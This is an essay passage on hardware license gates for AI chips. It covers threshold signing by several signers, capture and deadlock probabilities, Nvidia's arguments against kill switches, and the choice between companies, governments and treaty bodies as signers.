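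The government could also exempt itself, which is the greater danger if the worry is a coup. It could sign a ten-year license for its army's chips while everyone else applied weekly. Petrie and colleagues warn that states able to grant themselves permissions could undermine international rules. Outsiders might not find out, because a signature proves that the signer approved one license but doesn't show what else it approved. Petrie and Aarne think that proving a signer did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signer's key.

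### Three signatures out of five

Several signers can share the power, so that no one of them can issue a license alone. Suppose the laboratory with 100,000 chips needs approval from any three of five signers for another week's work:

1. Before production, each signer creates a key pair and stores the private key in a tamper-resistant device. The manufacturer builds the five public keys and the number three into every chip's license check.
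2. The laboratory sends all five signers the same request, which lists the chips, the allowance and the purpose.
3. Each signer reviews the request separately. If a signer approves, its device signs a hash of each chip's license.
4. The laboratory collects the signatures and loads them into the chips. It can use any channel, because changing the license would invalidate the signatures.
5. Each chip checks the signatures against its stored keys. It ignores unknown signers and counts each signer only once, so nobody can sign three times.
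6. If the chip counts three valid signatures, it accepts the license. With only two, it stays locked.

The last two steps follow a procedure that Petrie and Aarne wrote for approving firmware updates. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a similar way to sign rules for AI systems, in which the signer's private key stays on a USB device. The signer's computer calculates the hash and the USB device signs it, so malware could show the signer a harmless license while sending the device the hash of a different one. If all the signers used the same software, three honest people could approve a license that none of them had read.

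The signers could instead hold shares of one private key, as in joint custody of a model's weights. Any three could produce a signature together without assembling the whole key. The chip would then need only one public key, saving space in a tiny off-switch block, but it couldn't identify which three had signed.

To see how much protection this offers, suppose each signer has a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. In general, if each of *n* signers has a probability *p* of being captured, the chance that an attacker controls at least *k* of them is

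P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signers from *n*. For three of five, this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. A single signer would give the attacker a 10% chance.

Honest signers also have to be available. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, again independently, the same formula gives a 0.1% chance that three or more are unavailable at once, so a legitimate run cannot get its license. The table compares this with the other possible thresholds.

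| Signatures required | Chance of an illegitimate approval | Chance of blocking a legitimate run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Below 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Three of five is a good compromise, but these chances are for a single request. A laboratory with weekly licenses makes 52 requests a year, so it would have about a 6% chance of at least one failure in that time if each week's outages were independent. It could apply again the next day, so most of these failures would be short.

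A captured signer might also block legitimate runs. If each signer had a 10% chance of refusing maliciously and a further 5% chance of being unavailable, legitimate requests would fail 2.7% of the time.

### When one event reaches every signer

The 0.9% figure assumes the signers are independent, which they often won't be. Five agencies may answer to one president, and five companies may receive the same secret court order. All five signers might keep their keys in the same model of device, with the same flaw. If they all rely on one safety report, a laboratory could deceive all five by falsifying it.

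Suppose there is a 5% chance of an event that puts all five signers under one attacker's control. To keep each signer's total risk at 10%, let each also have a 5.3% chance of capture when there is no such event. The chance of an illegitimate approval is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 = 0.051,

or 5.1%. This is six times the earlier figure, although no individual signer has become less trustworthy.

Requiring more signatures would barely help. Even if all five signers had to approve, the chance would still be 5%, because the event captures everyone at once. Adding a sixth agency under the same president would do very little for the same reason. The remedy is to choose signers whom no single person can dismiss, arrest, bankrupt or deceive.

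### Changes to the firmware and the keys

An attacker who can't get three signatures on a license may try to change the chip's firmware instead. If the vendor could still update the firmware alone, and had the same 10% chance of capture as each signer, the attacker's chance of getting past the gate would rise from 0.9% to 10.8%, with nearly all of that risk coming from the vendor.

The same problem arises with the list of signers. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change who approves future updates and how many votes those updates need. If any two of the five signers could replace the other three, two captured signers could appoint three allies and then approve whatever they liked. The chance of an illegitimate approval would then be 8.1%, the same as under a two-of-five rule.

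Updates and key changes therefore need at least as many signatures as licenses do. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. The range would have to be narrow, because if the smaller majority could extend the maximum license length from a week to ten years, it could disable the gate without changing the firmware.

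Requiring more signatures also delays repairs. If a hacker finds a flaw that unlocks every chip, waiting for each extra signature gives the hacker more time to use it. The vendor should probably have to sign updates as well, since it understands the chip best, but this would let the vendor block a repair.

Permanently wired keys prevent unauthorized changes, but the authority can't replace a signer whose key has leaked. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who gets one set can't unlock every chip.

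### How signers could abuse a veto

Aarne and Petrie discuss how states might control a shared set of rules inside flexHEG devices. In their basic design, every approver, probably a major state or bloc, must sign each rule change. This requirement protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks block any new restriction.

If a license requires every signer to approve a run, any one of them can stop it by refusing, so the most cautious signer has the most influence. But under a system that permits everything except what the rules ban, requiring unanimity makes it hard to forbid a run. Designers have to decide what the chip does when the signers disagree.

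In Aarne and Petrie's design, each update expires after a set period, such as three months, and the device locks unless it has a new one. This prevents owners from keeping old rules, but it also lets an approver coerce everyone by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips would gain the most from refusing, because its own chips would keep running after its rivals' chips stopped.

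Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of approvers could extend the old rules while negotiations continued. But with only three approvers, any two could threaten to withhold the extension from the third. If one approver were enough, it might agree to a stricter rule and then secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centers. The devices there could not detect that a newer rule existed. Signing devices that number everything they sign might prevent this, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

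They also suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough. All of those states would then have to agree before anyone's chips stopped, which would protect countries from being cut off from computing power. But each of those states could license its own dangerous run, so this rule (one-of-five in the table) offers almost no protection against a government that wants to exempt itself.

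### Nvidia's case against kill switches

The possibility of outside control over chips caused a dispute in the summer of 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips. The regulator also cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

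Nvidia then published a longer piece by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported on 6 August. Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes four main arguments against built-in controls that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent.

The first concerns security. A hardwired control is a single point of failure, and Reber calls building one "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers, so no one flaw can shut down a system. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and industry worked together to remove them. Reber thinks it would be perverse to start adding vulnerabilities on purpose. The possible damage is large because GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic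 systems.

Reber also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip the American government introduced in 1993 that let officials obtain the keys and read users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's ability to read messages reduced users' confidence.

His third argument is that kill switches would damage trust in American technology, and with it the country's economy and security. His fourth is that a phone's owner chooses whether to turn on remote wiping, but nobody can opt out of a switch in the hardware. Reber compares such a switch to a remote control for your car's parking brake, which the dealer keeps in case he decides you shouldn't be driving.

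### The replies

In a reply to Nvidia defending location checks, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access to a system. By that definition, a published license check is not a backdoor, because the buyer would know it was there, who held the keys and what would happen when a license expired. Independent experts could also look for flaws.

The Fund's other replies apply less well to a license gate. It says location checks differ from the Clipper chip because the checks need no new hardware, cannot read users' data and leave companies in control of the process. A license gate doesn't need to read users' data either, but the more secure designs do need new hardware, and the signers would control the process.

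Like Nvidia, the Fund opposes kill switches. Reber's argument is much more relevant to a licensing law like Foster's than to the Chip Security Act, which doesn't require a kill switch.

The simplest way to limit the harm from a license gate is to put it only in chips for large AI data centers. Aarne and Petrie want enforcement only in specialized AI chips, which would exclude most of the scanners and traffic systems that worry Reber.

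They also suggest exempting small users. A chip that could confirm it was in a small cluster, with too little network bandwidth to join a larger one, would run anything without a license. Authorities could also permanently approve particular jobs, such as running a model they had confirmed was safe. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic model even if the signers stopped answering.

Aarne and Petrie expect this kind of exemption to be very hard to build into early versions. It could also be a serious loophole. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, but separate copies of a finished model can run on separate machines. A faction with 100,000 chips and a stolen model could divide the chips into 12,500 exempt clusters of eight and run a copy on each, if the model was small enough to fit. The exemption would need either a low limit on cluster size or a restriction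 to approved jobs.

Grace periods help prevent accidental outages from stopping a run. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that signers have time to restore a broken connection or deliver licenses by satellite or on a physical storage device. However, a refusal then takes longer to take effect.

### The objections that remain

The replies answer the charge of secrecy well if the vendor publishes the design and lets outsiders compare it with real chips. Narrow scope and exemptions also answer most of the concern about hospitals, though they may not come soon enough for the first gated chips.

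Threshold signing only partly removes the single point of failure. If any three of five keys can sign a license, a thief needs three keys instead of one, but every chip still runs the same check, and a flaw in that check could unlock or disable all of them. Anyone who destroyed three of the keys would also stop the whole fleet once its licenses ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, but each backup adds another copy that could be stolen.

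The objection about trust is strongest when one country holds the keys. A Chinese company would be foolish to depend on chips that the US government could turn off, however well Nvidia documented the lock. Tom's Hardware reported that China had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's latest chips by October 2025, but did not connect the ban to the alleged backdoors. Giving China a share of the signing power would make the lock easier for Chinese buyers to accept, but American politicians would be more likely to object.

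Reber is right about consent. A license gate exists to overrule the owner, so it can't depend on the owner's continuing agreement. A buyer who knows about the lock consents when buying the chip, but someone who bought an ordinary H100 and later has to install a lock did not. Governments overrule owners of other dangerous things, such as explosives, so the lack of consent doesn't rule out a gate. It does mean that anyone proposing one needs to show that the danger justifies it.

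### Choose the signers

Possible signers differ in whom they could stop and in what would be likely to stop them from agreeing.

| Signers | Whom they could restrain | Who might escape or control them | Likely cause of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several AI companies | One company, or a rogue executive | A government that can give them all orders | Companies delay their competitors' runs |
| Branches of one government | The country's companies, and a leader who controls only one branch | A leader who controls every branch, or a foreign state | Parties withhold approval to win other disputes |
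| Several states | Companies in all of them, and any one government | A coalition with enough signatures, or a state that makes ungated chips | A trade dispute or military crisis |
| A treaty body | Companies and member governments | Whoever controls its leadership, or a state that leaves | Members disagree over rules or appointments |

Companies have the expertise to review a technical request, but they are also competitors. A company might reject a rival's run as unsafe to gain time to catch up. Companies might also approve one another's runs too readily, since each will need the others' signatures later.

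Signers from different branches of one government would be the easiest to arrange under national law, but their independence would depend on elections. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Democrats won control of Congress in November, starting 3 January. After that date, it would be harder for one party to control signers appointed by the president and Congress. *Governable AI* compares threshold signing to a vote by a parliamentary majority. In a parliamentary system, that majority usually supports the prime minister, so a majority rule would restrain the prime minister only if it also required opposition votes.

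A leader attempting a coup could arrest every signer in the country, so at least some of the necessary signatures would have to come from abroad. In a three-of-five system, no government should be able to command more than two of the signers, because with two it can neither approve nor block a run alone.

Major states probably wouldn't accept this. Aarne and Petrie expect them to demand a veto, because otherwise the other states could agree on rules that held back one country's chips or forced it to share its technology. In a three-of-five system, a state would need three votes to block a license by itself. Three votes are also enough to grant one, so a state with a veto would control the system. Requiring four votes would let a state with two votes block a run but not approve one by itself. According to the table, this would raise the chance of accidentally blocking a legitimate run from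 0.1% to 2.3%, not counting deliberate refusals.

States might also worry that a rival would secretly break its own locks. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether two states would keep an agreement. Let *V* be the value a state places on winning the AI race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1. Let *D* be the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The state should keep the agreement if

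*V*(1 − *D*)*q* < 1.

With *V* = 1.5 and *D* = 0.1, a state benefits from cheating only if *q* is above 0.74. When states only verify each other's behavior, a victim that detects cheating can respond immediately with its own chips, which keeps *q* low. When every chip has a lock, the victim's chips may stay locked while the cheater's are unlocked. If this raised *q* to 0.85, the left side would be 1.15 and the cheater would benefit.

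Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. A lock would be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage before others had time to respond. With near-real-time verification, that might mean gaining it within hours, which they don't find very plausible at present. In the model, losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic. Still, the model gives states a good reason not to require unanimity. If one state cheats, the others can quickly license their own chips as long as they don't need the cheater's signature.

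A treaty body would have permanent staff to inspect data centers and review requests. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the bodies that monitor nuclear materials and chemical weapons, and suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the computing limits as algorithms improve. But if the body held the only key, anyone who captured its leadership would control the whole system. It would be safer for the body to review requests and publish its findings while several states held the signing keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one key as a bloc.

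Having several states hold the authorization jointly, with a treaty body to advise them, would protect best against any one government but would be the hardest to arrange. Every major power would have to let other states help decide what may run on its most powerful computers. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anything like this will happen unless major governments come to believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.
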